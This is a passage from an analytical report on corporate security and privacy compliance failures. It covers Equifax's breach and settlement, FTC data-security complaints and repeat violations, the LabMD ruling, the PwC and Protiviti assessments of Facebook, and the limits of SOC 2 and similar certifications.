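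Neither Experian nor TransUnion would have met Equifax's patching deadline. Experian finished repairing its US applications on October 24, 2017. TransUnion patched some systems within days but did not deal with the last of them until August 2018, a year after Equifax patched the portal. TransUnion said some products needed a patch from an outside vendor and some of the machines were not internet-facing. It also took weeks to deploy its tools for blocking attacks, longer than Equifax. Neither competitor had a written policy on certificates, though both tracked them.

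The comparison supports the auditors' view that Equifax needed an inventory and a way to confirm patches, but only weakly, partly because it covers just three companies. Equifax produced over 43,000 of the roughly 45,000 pages that the subcommittee reviewed, so investigators knew far less about the other two, and much of what they knew came from the companies' own letters and briefings. The subcommittee also found no indication that anyone had tried to use the Struts flaw against Experian or TransUnion, so they may have been spared because attackers went elsewhere rather than because they kept inventories.

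### Equifax's own account

In the settlement, Equifax neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. It told the subcommittee that it had acted on vulnerabilities from the 2015 audit, even though it never repeated the audit. It also said that its IT and security departments were working to improve patching before the breach.

Most of the current and former managers whom the Senate subcommittee interviewed defended the security team. One called the response "not only defensible but justifiable" and blamed a sophisticated adversary. The attackers did hide their activity well once inside, but getting in took little skill. Mandiant said that someone with only basic knowledge of computers could have used the published attack code. The former chief information officer did not think that Equifax could have done anything differently. The director of the vulnerability team, however, gave the company's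 data security a C.

Two of the managers said people at other companies had told them the same thing could have happened at their companies too. This is hearsay, and it favors Equifax. If it is true, though, Equifax's practices may have been ordinary and its luck unusually bad. That would do little to excuse Equifax, and it would be worrying because other companies could be just as vulnerable.

### The settlement

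Equifax settled with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and 50 states and territories in July 2019 for at least $575 million, or about $4 per person affected. That included $300 million for credit monitoring and compensation, $175 million for the states and a $100 million penalty to the CFPB. If the compensation fund ran out, Equifax would pay up to $125 million more, for a maximum total of $700 million. In its securities filing, Equifax reported $180.5 million for the states and an additional $10 million penalty to New York's financial regulator.

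The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, requires Equifax to have a written security program for 20 years. Several terms match findings from the 2015 audit. Equifax must keep an inventory of its hardware and software, with each item's location, and confirm that staff have received and completed every instruction to patch. It must also limit unauthorized access through measures such as segmentation, and give employees a way to raise concerns with a senior manager. An outside assessor reviews the program every two years, and the board or one of its committees certifies compliance every year.

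Some of the order's terms are looser than Equifax's earlier rules or practice. The order requires patching deadlines to reflect the severity of the risk, but it doesn't set any in hours or days. It requires vulnerability testing at least once every four months, although Equifax was scanning monthly when the attackers got in. None of its twelve listed safeguards mentions certificates. A more general duty to test and adjust the program may cover these points, but it leaves more to the judgment of Equifax and its assessor.

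In *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2019), Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the settlement but called it "no substitute for preventing the breach in the first place." She argued that the breach was preventable and that "internal warnings went unheeded." She urged employees of any company that neglects privacy to report it to the FTC.

The FTC had good reason to want such tips because it had no power to examine credit bureaus routinely, as GAO explained in 2018, and typically had to wait for an incident. The CFPB could send examiners into the large bureaus but had no authority over the Safeguards Rule. An employee could have told the FTC about the overdue audit repairs, which many people at Equifax knew about. But nobody could have reported the unpatched portal, because the people who knew about the flaw did not know that the portal ran on Struts.

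### Hindsight and a single case

The House Oversight Committee called the breach "entirely preventable," and in one sense it was, since a timely patch would have kept the attackers from getting in that way. But people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An investigator who starts from the stolen data can trace the breach back to one mailing list and one expired certificate. In March 2017 these were two defects among thousands, and nobody knew which ones an attacker would use.

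The 2015 audit is the best evidence that criticism of Equifax's patching is not all hindsight. The auditors described the missing inventory and the honor system 16 months before the Struts alert, so knowledge of the breach could not have shaped their findings. The mailing list is weaker evidence of neglect, because investigators singled it out only after the breach. The investigators also had an incomplete record. On August 22, 2017, Equifax ordered employees to preserve documents about the breach, but it did not start archiving the chat messages in which they had discussed it until September 15.

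The case also can't establish how much each failure mattered. A patch would have stopped the attackers from getting in through this flaw, a valid certificate might have exposed them in May, and segmentation might have limited them to three databases. Since each of these safeguards could have prevented much of the harm, it makes little sense to assign each failure a percentage of the blame.

The case shows that a large company can have a strict rule, test it, learn in writing that it isn't working, and still not have fixed the problem nearly two years later. The case doesn't show how often this leads to a breach, and companies that were never breached have little reason to publish their audits.

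## What recurs in FTC data-security cases and repeat violations

The FTC began suing companies over weak data security in 2005. Companies had settled the vast majority of these cases by 2015, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* and noted the pattern. Each settled case has a complaint that describes what the company promised and what investigators believe it did. Comparing several complaints can show whether Equifax's failures were unique to Equifax.

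Five complaints describe daily practice in detail. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2012) concerns Wyndham, a hotel company. Hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. The others are *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, on the ride-hailing company; *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC*, on an online alcohol marketplace; *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc*, on Marriott and Starwood, a hotel chain Marriott bought in 2016; and *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc*, on a web-hosting company.

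Two more cases involve companies that had already settled with the FTC once. The FTC (2015) announced its second settlement with LifeLock, which sells identity-theft protection, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) contains later charges against Twitter.

### Nine promises by seven companies

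| Company and year of charges | What it promised | What the government alleged | How the gap came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyndham, 2012 | Privacy policy: "industry standard practices," including firewalls | Card numbers in readable text; no firewalls between hotels, head office and the internet | Guests and a card issuer reported fraud | At least 21 months |
| Uber, 2018 (staff access) | Public statement: specialists constantly monitor employees' access to customer data | Slow follow-up of alerts; for about six months, monitoring only of prominent users' accounts | Not stated | About nine months at its worst |
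| Uber, 2018 (stored data) | Privacy policy: encryption and firewalls | Database backups in readable text | Two breaches; in the second, an attacker demanded money | At least two and a half years |
| Drizly, 2022 | Privacy policy: standard practices such as encryption | Logins for its systems stored with its code; written rules not enforced | News reports that customers' accounts were for sale | At least two years |
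| Starwood, 2024 | Internal policy: multi-factor authentication for remote access to sensitive systems | Staff did not follow the policy | Investigations of breaches | Not stated; investigators found it missing after two breaches |
| GoDaddy, 2025 (patching) | Internal policy: critical patches within 30 days | Patching left to product teams, with no central record | A website failure led to an outside investigation | At least two years |
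| GoDaddy, 2025 (logs) | Internal policy: keep security logs for at least a year | Some logs kept for seven days, others not at all | Investigators could not trace an intruder | At least two years |
| LifeLock, 2015 | Advertising: the same safeguards as financial institutions | No comprehensive security program | Not public | About 18 months |
| Twitter, 2022 | Prompts to users: phone numbers and email addresses would protect their accounts | Twitter also used them to target advertising | Twitter disclosed it | More than six years |

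Only the Starwood and GoDaddy rows compare practice with an internal rule. The others compare it with the company's public statements, which were usually too general to test. Some of the wording was boilerplate. Uber and Drizly both promised "standard, industry-wide, commercially reasonable security practices" and gave nearly the same examples. Wyndham and Starwood both warned customers that guaranteed security does not exist "either on or off the Internet," and both mentioned the same class of digital certificate from the same supplier.

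The most likely explanation is that lawyers copied a common model. A copied sentence can still be true, but it is poor evidence that anyone checked it against the company's systems before publishing it. Meyer and Rowan would predict something close to this, since respectable websites are supposed to have a privacy policy.

### The failures that recur

The five detailed complaints overlap a good deal.

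| Alleged failure | Companies |
|---|---|
| Left open a weakness that an earlier incident had exposed | All five |
| Monitored its systems or its employees' access poorly | All five |
| Did not require multi-factor authentication where it was needed | Uber, Drizly, Marriott, GoDaddy |
| Did not check whether staff or partners followed security rules | Wyndham, Drizly, GoDaddy |
| Lacked an adequate inventory of machines | Wyndham, GoDaddy |
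| Had no senior executive in charge of security | Drizly |

The companies had unusually specific warnings. In May 2014 an intruder entered Uber's cloud storage with an access key that an engineer had posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing website. In 2016 intruders got in with another key, which an engineer had left in a private area of GitHub. The intruders said they had reached that area with passwords exposed in other companies' breaches, and Uber had not required a second proof of identity there. They took about 25.6 million names and email addresses, among other data. Uber paid them $100,000 through its program that rewards people who report security flaws. Uber did not tell its customers or the FTC for a year, although the FTC was investigating its security at the time.

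The FTC published this account in 2018. Drizly, which Uber bought in 2021, still kept logins for its own systems on GitHub, even though outsiders had found some of its logins there in 2018 and used its servers to mine cryptocurrency. In April 2018, Drizly gave an executive access to its code for a one-day programming event and never withdrew it. He used a seven-character password that he also used elsewhere. In July 2020 an intruder got in through his account and took data on 2.5 million customers.

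At Wyndham, poor monitoring and a poor inventory of computers made each other worse. In May 2008, intruders guessing passwords locked users out of their accounts, including 212 accounts in one instance. Such lockouts are a well-known sign of an attack. Wyndham's staff traced the attempts to two computers on the network but could not locate them, and took almost four months to discover that the intruders had succeeded.

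GoDaddy knew even less about its machines. Its main inventory covered about 15,000 devices in September 2020, but the company eventually identified about 450,000. An intruder spent six months in its network before a separate attack took down the company's home page and prompted GoDaddy to search. GoDaddy missed one compromised file when it cleaned up, and in December 2022 an intruder, probably the same one, used that file to get in.

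The Marriott case shows that a security review can miss an ongoing breach even when the reviewer has a strong reason to look for one. Marriott was paying $12.2 billion for Starwood and spent ten months examining its security, including the causes of a breach that Starwood had just disclosed. Other intruders had been inside Starwood's network since July 2014. Marriott did not detect them until September 2018, almost two years after it took over the network, and they reached 339 million customer records.

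The lack of a responsible executive appears in only one case, Drizly's. The company had hired senior executives for finance, marketing, human resources and several other functions, but none for security. The problem may be more common than this suggests, because investigators can document a missing firewall more easily than a vague division of responsibility. At GoDaddy, for example, product teams were nominally responsible for patching, but nobody could see whether they had done it.

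Some of the overlap may come from how the FTC chooses and writes its cases. Its lawyers presumably draw on earlier complaints and look for failures they know how to plead. They also have reason to pursue companies that hackers have breached repeatedly, which would make ignored warnings look more common than they are. The agency drops most of its data-breach investigations, according to Threatpost's *FTC Closes 70 Percent of Data Breach Investigations, Weighing PCI-DSS Standard*.

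The complaints are also only allegations. The Third Circuit upheld the FTC's authority over data security in August 2015, but it assumed the agency's account of Wyndham was true, as courts do at that stage of a case. Wyndham settled about three and a half months later (GigaLaw, *Wyndham Settles with FTC After Three Data Breaches*, 2015), so no court decided whether that account was true.

The largest limitation of this evidence is that it covers only companies the FTC charged. Guests, a card issuer, an extortionist and reporters exposed several of these failures, and a company that escaped such attention would not appear in the series. Four of the five companies lacked multi-factor authentication somewhere important, but we can't tell from the complaints whether lacking it predicts a breach without knowing how many unbreached companies also lacked it.

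### LifeLock and Twitter

The government alleged that LifeLock and Twitter broke promises they had made to it. LifeLock paid $12 million in 2010 to settle charges by the FTC and 35 states that it had made false claims about its services, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A court order then required it to run a comprehensive security program, have a qualified outsider assess the program every two years, and stop deceptive advertising.

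In July 2015 the FTC asked the court to hold LifeLock in contempt. It alleged that the company had gone without an adequate security program from October 2012 to March 2014. It also alleged that LifeLock had exaggerated its safeguards, falsely advertised that it sent alerts "as soon as" it saw signs of identity theft, and broken the order's record-keeping rules. LifeLock settled for $100 million, then the most the FTC had obtained for violation of an order.

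The commissioners voted three to one. Ohlhausen (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, pointed out that reputable outside firms had certified LifeLock's compliance with the payment card industry's security standard and that there was no evidence of a breach of subscribers' data. Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which she did not think the FTC had. The majority replied in *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that certifications are an important consideration but are not decisive if investigators find security failures that put data at risk.

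The FTC filed its evidence under seal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the majority or Ohlhausen was right. If the majority was right, LifeLock passed outside reviews while under a court order without having an adequate program. If Ohlhausen was right, the FTC obtained $100 million from a company whose program was adequate. Both possibilities reflect poorly on the 2010 order. It required LifeLock to have a program "designed to protect" personal information, and five years later the commissioners could not agree on whether the company had one.

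Twitter's violation was simpler. In 2011 the FTC had charged Twitter with misleading users about their privacy and with failing, among other things, to restrict employees' access to private information according to their jobs. The resulting order, which Twitter's general counsel signed, prohibited the company from misrepresenting how it protected nonpublic information, expressly including email addresses and mobile phone numbers.

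According to the U.S. Department of Justice, from May 2013 Twitter asked users for phone numbers to secure their accounts without telling them that it also used the numbers for advertising. Advertisers could upload customer lists, which Twitter matched to its users by email address from January 2014 and by phone number from September 2014. By the time Twitter stopped the practice in September 2019, more than 140 million people had given it a phone number or email address for security purposes. About 104 million of them did so because Twitter asked them to prove who they were, often after detecting suspicious activity on their accounts.

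In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about 5 percent of its advertising revenue for 2019 alone. Its profit from matching these phone numbers and email addresses isn't public, so it is impossible to say whether that profit exceeded the penalty.

Three months later, the public learned of a much broader accusation by Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who ran Twitter's security from November 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. In a whistleblower disclosure to the FTC and other agencies, he alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and was not on course to do so. He also said that about half of its employees had access to its live systems and user data, and that about half of its servers ran outdated software. Twitter replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

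Zatko was in a position to know, and his claim about access concerned the same weakness that the FTC had charged in 2011. But he had a grievance, and his disclosure, like an FTC complaint, was an allegation rather than a finding. The FTC's second case against Twitter, settled in May 2022, was about advertising. If Zatko was right, it left out the larger violation. In September 2022 he told a Senate committee that the FTC was not equipped to oversee large technology companies and let them assess themselves.

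Both companies had agreed to a 20th-century style of supervision, in which the regulator set a general duty and waited for reports. Such an order made later misconduct more expensive but did not let the agency see daily work. We can't tell from two cases how often these orders fail, because the FTC has no violation to announce when a company complies.

A further problem, according to one critic in a publication of the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2018), is that a company's second offense often falls outside the wording of its first settlement. Companies negotiate that wording with good lawyers. The FTC caught Twitter because Twitter's order contained a broad ban on misrepresentation. A broad duty to have reasonable security is much harder to enforce, as the FTC learned in its case against a small medical laboratory.

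### LabMD v. FTC

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. Around 2005 someone installed a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, and exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. A security company found the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, the security company passed the information to the FTC, which brought a complaint in 2013.

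An administrative judge dismissed the complaint in November 2015, finding that the FTC had not proved that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reversed him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to establish a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD, which had stopped operating by then, appealed.

In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw the order out. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair to consumers. But it objected that the order required the company to replace its whole program with a reasonable one, without giving a usable definition of "reasonable" or prohibiting any particular practice.

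The judges explained the difficulty by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. Suppose the FTC asks a court to punish LabMD for lacking some safeguard. The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable program would include it, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order doesn't mention the safeguard, so the court has no clear command to enforce. If the court sides with the FTC anyway, it adds a requirement to the order after the fact, and by repeating this it could end up managing LabMD's security itself.

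This resembles Ohlhausen's objection in LifeLock, where she cited earlier cases in which courts refused to find contempt because experts disagreed. It is also consistent with Wyndham, in which the Third Circuit had held that a company is entitled to fair notice of what the FTC Act means, but not to certainty about which security practices the FTC thinks the Act requires. An order addressed to one company, which can be fined for breaking it, has to be more precise than a statute addressed to every business.

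### More specific orders

The FTC had already begun to write more specific orders. Its 2015 settlement with Wyndham required the outside assessor to certify that it was independent. When the agency learned of Uber's second breach, it withdrew a settlement it had proposed in August 2017 and negotiated another. According to the FTC, the new order, announced two months before the LabMD ruling, required Uber's program to cover access-key management and secure cloud storage, the two things that had gone wrong.

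After the LabMD ruling, specific terms became the norm in FTC data-security orders. Andrew Smith, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described the changes in January 2020 and named the ruling as one reason for them. The changes fall into three groups.

First, orders now list safeguards that someone can test. For example, the FTC's settlement with GoDaddy, finalized in 2025, requires the company to disconnect hardware whose software no longer receives security updates, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC settlement requires disconnection of hardware from all no longer supported software* (2025). In the fall of 2019, GoDaddy had about 30,000 servers running unsupported operating systems, although its own standards prohibited them. An assessor can check for such servers by scanning the network, without experts having to debate what is reasonable.

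Second, assessors have to justify their conclusions. The 2019 Equifax order requires the assessor to identify the evidence for each one, take its own samples, interview employees and review documents. The FTC can also approve the assessor for each two-year period. In principle, this stops a company from keeping an assessor who asks too little, although Equifax still hires and pays the assessor.

Third, a senior officer or the board must certify every year that the company has complied. This requirement is meant to make executives ask for proof before they sign. The order against Drizly also binds its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, personally. The FTC said he had presided over the company's unlawful practices, and his obligations can still apply if he moves to another company.

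These terms address the failures in the complaints fairly well. A list of safeguards would have helped in LifeLock, where the commissioners argued over a general standard, and independent sampling might have found GoDaddy's unpatched servers. The terms would have done less to stop Twitter from using phone numbers for advertising, because an assessor sampling security controls has no particular reason to look at how the advertising department uses contact details. Specific terms also have drawbacks. A safeguard that is sensible in 2025 may be obsolete long before a 20-year order expires, and a company that concentrates on the listed items may neglect the rest, a danger Wijen described in sustainability standards.

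None of the FTC documents behind these cases measures whether the newer terms improved security. LifeLock and Twitter were under orders from 2010 and 2011, so their failures are evidence only about the old terms. Comparing old and new orders would be difficult because the FTC issues only a handful of data-security orders a year, it changed several terms at about the same time, and breaches are too rare to be a good measure of success.

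Outside assessors are supposed to report every two years on whether each company's safeguards work. Their reports would be a better source, but the FTC does not publish them by default. Researchers and advocacy groups have had to request them under freedom of information law, and IAPP described the copies they received as heavily redacted.

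## Outside assessments that passed failing programs

Outsiders know more about Facebook's assessments than about most, because reporters and privacy groups obtained parts of them. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reported three times between 2013 and 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were effective. In June 2019 PwC reported that they were not. The next month Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order that required the assessments.

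### What the FTC expected

The 2012 order settled charges that Facebook had exposed details about its users without the consent it legally needed. According to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, the order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how much access it gave third parties to users' information, or what it did to verify those third parties' privacy protections. Facebook also had to run a written privacy program and have an outsider assess it every two years for 20 years.

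FTC officials told the public to expect a thorough check. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would check on companies to "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies. In a 2012 letter, the FTC said the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' information throughout each two-year period. Gray (2018), who had worked at the FTC, points out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that the order itself required only a program "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks. A company could argue that it had addressed a risk by writing a policy about it.

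### PwC's method and its 2017 opinion

PwC carried out an attestation, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on management's assertion, meaning what a company's managers have said about its controls. Facebook chose this over several other available kinds of audit. In letters to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described a privacy program with nine assertions and 61 controls supporting them. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) that a company in Facebook's position also chooses the standard its assessor applies and can change it from one assessment to the next.

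The assessments were also limited in scope. In response to an FTC question, PwC said in 2015 that it had left out companies that Facebook had bought but still ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. The FTC asked about this again in June 2017 after receiving the next report, so someone at the agency was reading the assessments closely enough to question their scope.

That next report covered the two years to February 11, 2017. PwC concluded that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the full opinion, which PwC described in its closing words as "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion."

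In late 2015, during those two years, Facebook learned that the developer of a quiz app had broken its rules by selling data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Estimates of the number of people affected later rose to 87 million. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) dates the app's data collection to 2014, when Facebook still allowed it. That would put the collection in the previous assessment period and the discovery in this one. EPIC says the collection ran from 2014 to 2016. The difference in dates does little to excuse PwC, which gave a favorable opinion for both periods. The redacted 2017 report doesn't show whether Facebook told PwC about the sale.

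PwC had also assessed Google, which was under a similar order, and reported in 2012 that Google had a comprehensive privacy program. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Google had been bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, and the FTC sued. PwC's report covered the period when this happened, but Gray found no mention of it in the public version.

### The control on device makers

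PwC did find one relevant weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. Facebook gave phone makers and other manufacturers special access to users' profiles so that they could build Facebook into their devices, but they first had to complete a certification process. PwC reported seeing little evidence that Facebook checked what manufacturers told it in that process. It warned that the lack of monitoring made it harder to detect apps that applied users' privacy settings wrongly.

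Hardly anyone outside the FTC knew about this. Facebook announced that an independent audit had found its practices sufficient, and gave the Associated Press a redacted copy of the auditor's letter (Ortutay, 2013, *Facebook*).

Facebook then replaced the control with one that required manufacturers to agree to its data use policy. Facebook no longer had to show that it had validated their compliance. In a 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, a Facebook vice president wrote that PwC's tests of the new control listed no exceptions. By then the *New York Times* had reported that some manufacturers could retrieve information even about users' friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. Facebook argued that the order allowed this because the manufacturers counted as service providers.

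The exception disappeared from the reports because Facebook changed the test, and the published account does not suggest that Facebook had started checking the manufacturers. Facebook may have had other reasons for changing the test, and MLex does not report that any manufacturer misused the data.

### How an accurate opinion can miss a risk

Suppose an assessor tests a control like the new one. The work might go as follows:

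1. Managers assert that the company shares data only with partners that can protect it.
2. They choose a control to support the assertion, which is that every partner must accept the data use policy.
3. The assessor picks a sample of partners and asks for proof that each one accepted.
4. The company produces all the acceptances, so the assessor lists no exceptions.
5. The assessor concludes that the controls in management's description were effective.

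A partner could accept the policy and then ignore it, and the assessor's results in steps 3 and 4 would still be correct, because nobody in this procedure checks what the partner does with the data. The control operates effectively but is poorly designed, and a reader who sees only the conclusion will probably assume the data is safe.

Gray calls such assessments potentially circular, since the assessor may certify that a program is reasonable because management says it is. She adds that the FTC's privacy cases have mostly involved problems that companies overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and a list of risks written by the company is unlikely to include those. The evidence can also be weak, since a "test" in auditors' language may be an interview with an employee, and MLex reports that written policies often count as evidence. Gray cites a security specialist's example in which one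 reviewer checks that the company has a strong password policy, while another tries to set a weak password to see whether the system accepts it.

The circularity doesn't fully excuse the assessor. As Gray reads the accounting profession's standards, a client may not choose criteria that leave out factors important enough to change the conclusion. She thinks any serious privacy assessment would need a map of where users' data goes, and she saw no sign of one in the redacted Google and Facebook reports. The FTC can also object to a narrow assessment. In 2017 it accused Upromise, a college-savings company under an earlier order, of submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope."

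### PwC's reversal and the $5 billion penalty

PwC's last assessment under the 2012 order covered 2017 to early 2019, when Congress was holding hearings on Facebook and the FTC had reopened its investigation. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC could not complete the assessment, but wrote that if it had, it would have found the controls not effective enough to give reasonable assurance. Facebook had not properly authorized outside developers, vetted new products or managed employees' privacy training. Its procedure for privacy incidents, including misuse of data by third parties, "was not appropriately designed and implemented."

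Facebook would have needed that procedure when it learned about Cambridge Analytica in 2015. The procedure may have been adequate then and deteriorated later, but it seems more likely that PwC examined it more closely once everyone else was doing so. PwC reached the opposite conclusion under the same order, so the attestation format can't fully explain the earlier opinions.

PwC sent Facebook the report on June 6, 2019, about seven weeks before the settlement. The FTC alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy, let third parties harvest their data and failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program. Facebook's $5 billion penalty equaled about 30 percent of its revenue for the previous quarter. Both Democratic commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement was too weak.

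The FTC had never imposed a penalty of this size. Berkeley law scholar Chris Hoofnagle had argued in a 2016 article that fines would have to reach nine figures to change a dominant platform's behavior, and that agencies generally lacked the authority and political will to impose them. Regulators therefore rely on monitoring, he wrote in the abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*. He also thought many policymakers mistook the resulting assessments for formal audits.

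### Protiviti's assessment under stricter rules

The new order took effect in April 2020. It required an FTC-approved assessor, a privacy committee of independent directors and quarterly certifications by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. The assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, had to identify "gaps and weaknesses," and it did find some. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) reported on the executive summary of Protiviti's assessment.

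| | PwC, 2017 | Protiviti, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two years to February 2017 | First six months of the rebuilt program, to April 2021 |
| Scope | Facebook's program; independently run affiliates only where they used its controls | A program covering ten areas that the new order specified |
| Benchmark | Management's own assertions and controls | Principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
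| Evidence | PwC's tests of the controls that management listed | Protiviti's own review, without relying on management's assertions |
| Finding | Controls effective enough for reasonable assurance | Suitable structure, but "substantial additional work is required" |

In a report of more than 230 pages, Protiviti credited Facebook with large investments and said that the main elements of an effective program were in place. In Facebook's public account of the findings, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, described the recommendations as what one would expect for a complex program at an early stage.

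The two assessments aren't a fair test of the firms, although Protiviti's method looks better than PwC's. The firms examined different programs, and the new order required Protiviti to report weaknesses. The program Protiviti examined was also only six months old, so it was bound to have some.

The public can't judge how serious the weaknesses were. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that Facebook and the FTC blacked out the details before releasing the summary, including the number of documents and interviews. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the FTC must accept a company's claim that material is confidential unless the agency can show that the company doesn't treat it as confidential. In its letter delivering the report, Facebook (2021) compared the work with PwC's 2017 assessment, but the figures are blacked out.

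The FTC did use this report in May 2023, when it alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had violated the 2020 order, and it proposed stricter terms. Appel (2023) wrote that the alleged violations came to light after the assessor found gaps and weaknesses in the company's program. In the earlier Google and Facebook cases, the FTC had acted after press reports.

Meta disputed the charge. In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta said that it had complied with every requirement after the first assessment and that the next assessment had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours. In a later filing, Meta (2024) said that it had addressed all of the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the program's design. By January 2025, the case had reached the question whether the FTC had the authority to modify its order, according to the FTC's case page,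 *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

If a candid report can lead to new charges, other companies will have more reason to want an uncritical assessor, so the FTC's power to approve assessors matters more.

### The defense of attestations

Accountants can reply that an attestation is meant to test the client's description of its controls, not to investigate the client. To find a data sale that the client hadn't mentioned, an assessor would have to question developers and search systems outside the list of controls, which would cost much more. An FTC enforcement official predicted in 2011 that an assessment might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 200,000 hours that Meta reported in 2023 would cost $20 million.

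Commissioner Slaughter said in 2018 that FTC enforcement extends "far beyond what can be gleaned from an isolated assessment," as IAPP reported. An agency that uses several sources is less likely to be misled when an assessment is wrong.

This is a better defense of PwC than of the FTC, which had told the public that auditors would certify that users' information was protected. Vladeck later conceded to MLex that "we probably would write them differently." The defense of PwC is also only partial, because the firm's opinion said that Facebook had performed 61 controls and gave reasonable assurance that those controls protected privacy.

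Assessments may also prevent failures, which then never become news. If Facebook had responded to PwC's 2013 exception by checking manufacturers, the *New York Times* might have had nothing to report in 2018, and nobody would have credited PwC. Facebook told the FTC that Protiviti's comments led to immediate improvements "in multiple instances," but the public version of the letter doesn't describe them. The known cases show that a favorable opinion can coexist with a serious violation, but not how often this happens, because the released documents contain no count of the problems that assessors found and companies fixed.

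### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and payment-card assessments

Most companies never deal with an FTC assessor. They prove their security to business customers with commercial reports and certificates, which have some of the same limits.

| Document | What the reviewer tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Whether the controls are suitably designed on one date | Whether staff follow them afterwards |
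| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Design, and whether the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months | Systems outside the company's description |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks | Units outside the certified scope; most detail about individual controls |
| Payment-card assessment | A detailed list of requirements for systems that handle card data | Other data; changes after the assessment |

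SOC 2 reports are attestations by accounting firms, and Gray thinks PwC's Facebook reports were probably of this type. A Type 2 report is more useful than a Type 1 report because it covers whether controls operated effectively and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. A customer who reads only the opinion will miss most of that. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, points out that SOC 2 was not designed to guarantee security.

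ISO 27001, an international standard, leaves companies a good deal of choice about which risks to accept and which controls to use. A security specialist quoted by Gray compared certification to a high jump in which the company designs the bar, documents its height and then jumps over it. He said he would trust the certificate more if companies published their risk assessments, so customers could see how high the bar was.

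The payment-card standard gives companies less freedom, because the card industry writes the requirements. Large merchants generally need a formal assessment, while many smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. Target, the US retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, attackers got into its network with a contractor's stolen login and took about 40 million card numbers. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time. The assessor may have been right that Target met the standard in September, but passing did not protect customers who shopped there later that year.

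Card companies have argued that breached merchants were not compliant when they were breached. If so, a yearly assessment is a poor guide to a merchant's compliance during the rest of the year. Gray notes that in 2016 the FTC began studying the firms that do these assessments, with no known result by the time she wrote.

### The allegations against Delve

All of these reviews depend on an outsider doing some testing. In March 2026 a pseudonymous writer alleged that customers of Delve, a start-up that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other certifications, had often received reports without any real testing. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at MIT, which Delve's founders had attended, identified the writer as a former client. Delve had raised $32 million in July 2025 and was valued at $300 million.

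DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, made three main accusations against the company: that it supplied customers with invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place; that it wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the customer; and that it sent nearly all its customers to two audit firms that signed whatever they received. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo.

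Delve denied the accusations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, Inc. reported. It also described itself as an automation platform that provides templates to auditors. Accorp, one of the two audit firms, denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. Templates could explain why hundreds of companies described their controls in the same words, but not why somebody wrote conclusions before seeing the evidence, if that happened.

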